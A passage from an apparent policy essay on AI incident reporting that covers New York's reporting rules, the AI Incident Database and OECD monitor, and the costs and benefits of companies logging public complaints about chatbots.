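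New York's wording closes part of the gap because the reporting period starts once a company has facts that make it reasonable to believe an incident has occurred, even if nobody there has formally decided so. It still doesn't require anyone to look for those facts. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Ordinary people cannot sue under the act.

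### Public incident databases

Two public databases record incidents whether or not a company reports them. One, the AI Incident Database, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports about the same event into one numbered incident. In late November 2026, its *ChatGPT users* page listed incidents numbered as high as 1783. Dai and colleagues gave the latest number as 1075 in June 2025, so the database has added about 40 incidents a month across all kinds of AI systems.

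People make far more complaints than that. Rowe and colleagues' Reddit data suggest about 400,000 posts describing harm from AI in 18 months. The database clearly records only a small selection of what goes wrong, though it isn't missing 400,000 incidents, because many of those posts concern minor annoyances or the same event.

Which incidents enter the AI Incident Database depends heavily on what journalists find interesting. The database describes its contents as representative of "public incidents", not of everything the industry knows about. A research assistant built much of the original collection by searching Google and reading promising links on the first three pages of results.

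The entries vary widely in seriousness. One concerns the death of Adam Raine and links to nine reports. Another links to three reports about a couple who were stranded after a hike in Japan because ChatGPT reportedly gave them the wrong cable car hours. A voter who missed a registration deadline because of a similar mistake would be included only if somebody made the story public.

An entry also does not mean that AI was found to have caused the harm. According to one entry, a 15-year-old in Argentina reportedly discussed a planned school shooting with ChatGPT, but public reporting does not establish what the chatbot answered. The database's editors are right to include such cases with a warning, since waiting for proof would exclude many serious ones. But any count of the entries includes allegations as well as established facts.

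The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. It takes news from a service called Event Registry and keeps the events that involve AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the results probably cover only a subset of incidents worldwide. By early 2025 the OECD was developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and planned to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

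These databases are useful to companies mainly as a check on their own complaint systems. If a developer finds a death linked to its chatbot in the AI Incident Database but not in its own records, its complaint system missed something. The databases provide poor early warning of most faults, because a complaint usually appears in them only after a journalist has noticed it.

### The case against logging every post

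The most obvious objection is volume. If a company receives 50,000 reports a week and an employee needs three minutes to read each one, reading them all takes 2,500 hours, or more than 60 full-time employees. If software groups the reports and passes on one in 50 for an employee to spend half an hour on, the work falls to 500 hours, or about 13 employees. Large AI companies can afford that. The company would also need to check a random sample of the reports the software sets aside, because some will be set aside wrongly. The EU code already reduces the paperwork by letting a company add similar serious incidents to its report on the first.

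Privacy is a better objection to treating public complaints as incident reports. In 2025, Anthropic's rules limited when its engineers could read users' conversations, and users would have reason to worry if every angry post led a company to search their chats. But a company can log the date, the alleged harm and a link to the post without opening any conversation, then ask the person for permission to read more. A serious allegation about someone who has died needs a different procedure, perhaps one that requires the family's consent and records who looked at what.

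Companies can also reasonably say that they cannot verify most posts, but they can log a complaint without believing it. A hospital records a patient's suspicion that a medicine made them ill before anyone knows whether it did. The EU code also allows for uncertainty by letting a company file an incomplete report if it says what is missing.

Logging complaints also makes abuse easier to detect. A group can waste employees' time by flooding a company with false complaints, and a rule that triggered a rollback after a certain number of complaints would invite attack. A log shows when the complaints arrived and how similar they are, which a company without records would have to judge from memory.

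Companies may also worry, though they are less likely to say so, that a written record of what they knew and when could help someone who sues them. Keeping reports confidential reduces that worry, which is partly why California exempts them from public records requests, but it also prevents the public from checking whether companies and officials act on the reports.

Aviation has a better compromise. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, one of the schemes that inspired Dai and colleagues, lets American pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and near misses in confidence. NASA runs it, so the reports do not go first to an airline or to the regulator that could punish the pilot. Staff remove identifying details and publish many of the individual reports, so outsiders can study what went wrong. Chatbot users lack a pilot's training, and removing names from an intimate conversation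 may not hide whose it was. Even so, an independent body could publish short accounts of individual chatbot failures, naming the product but not the user.
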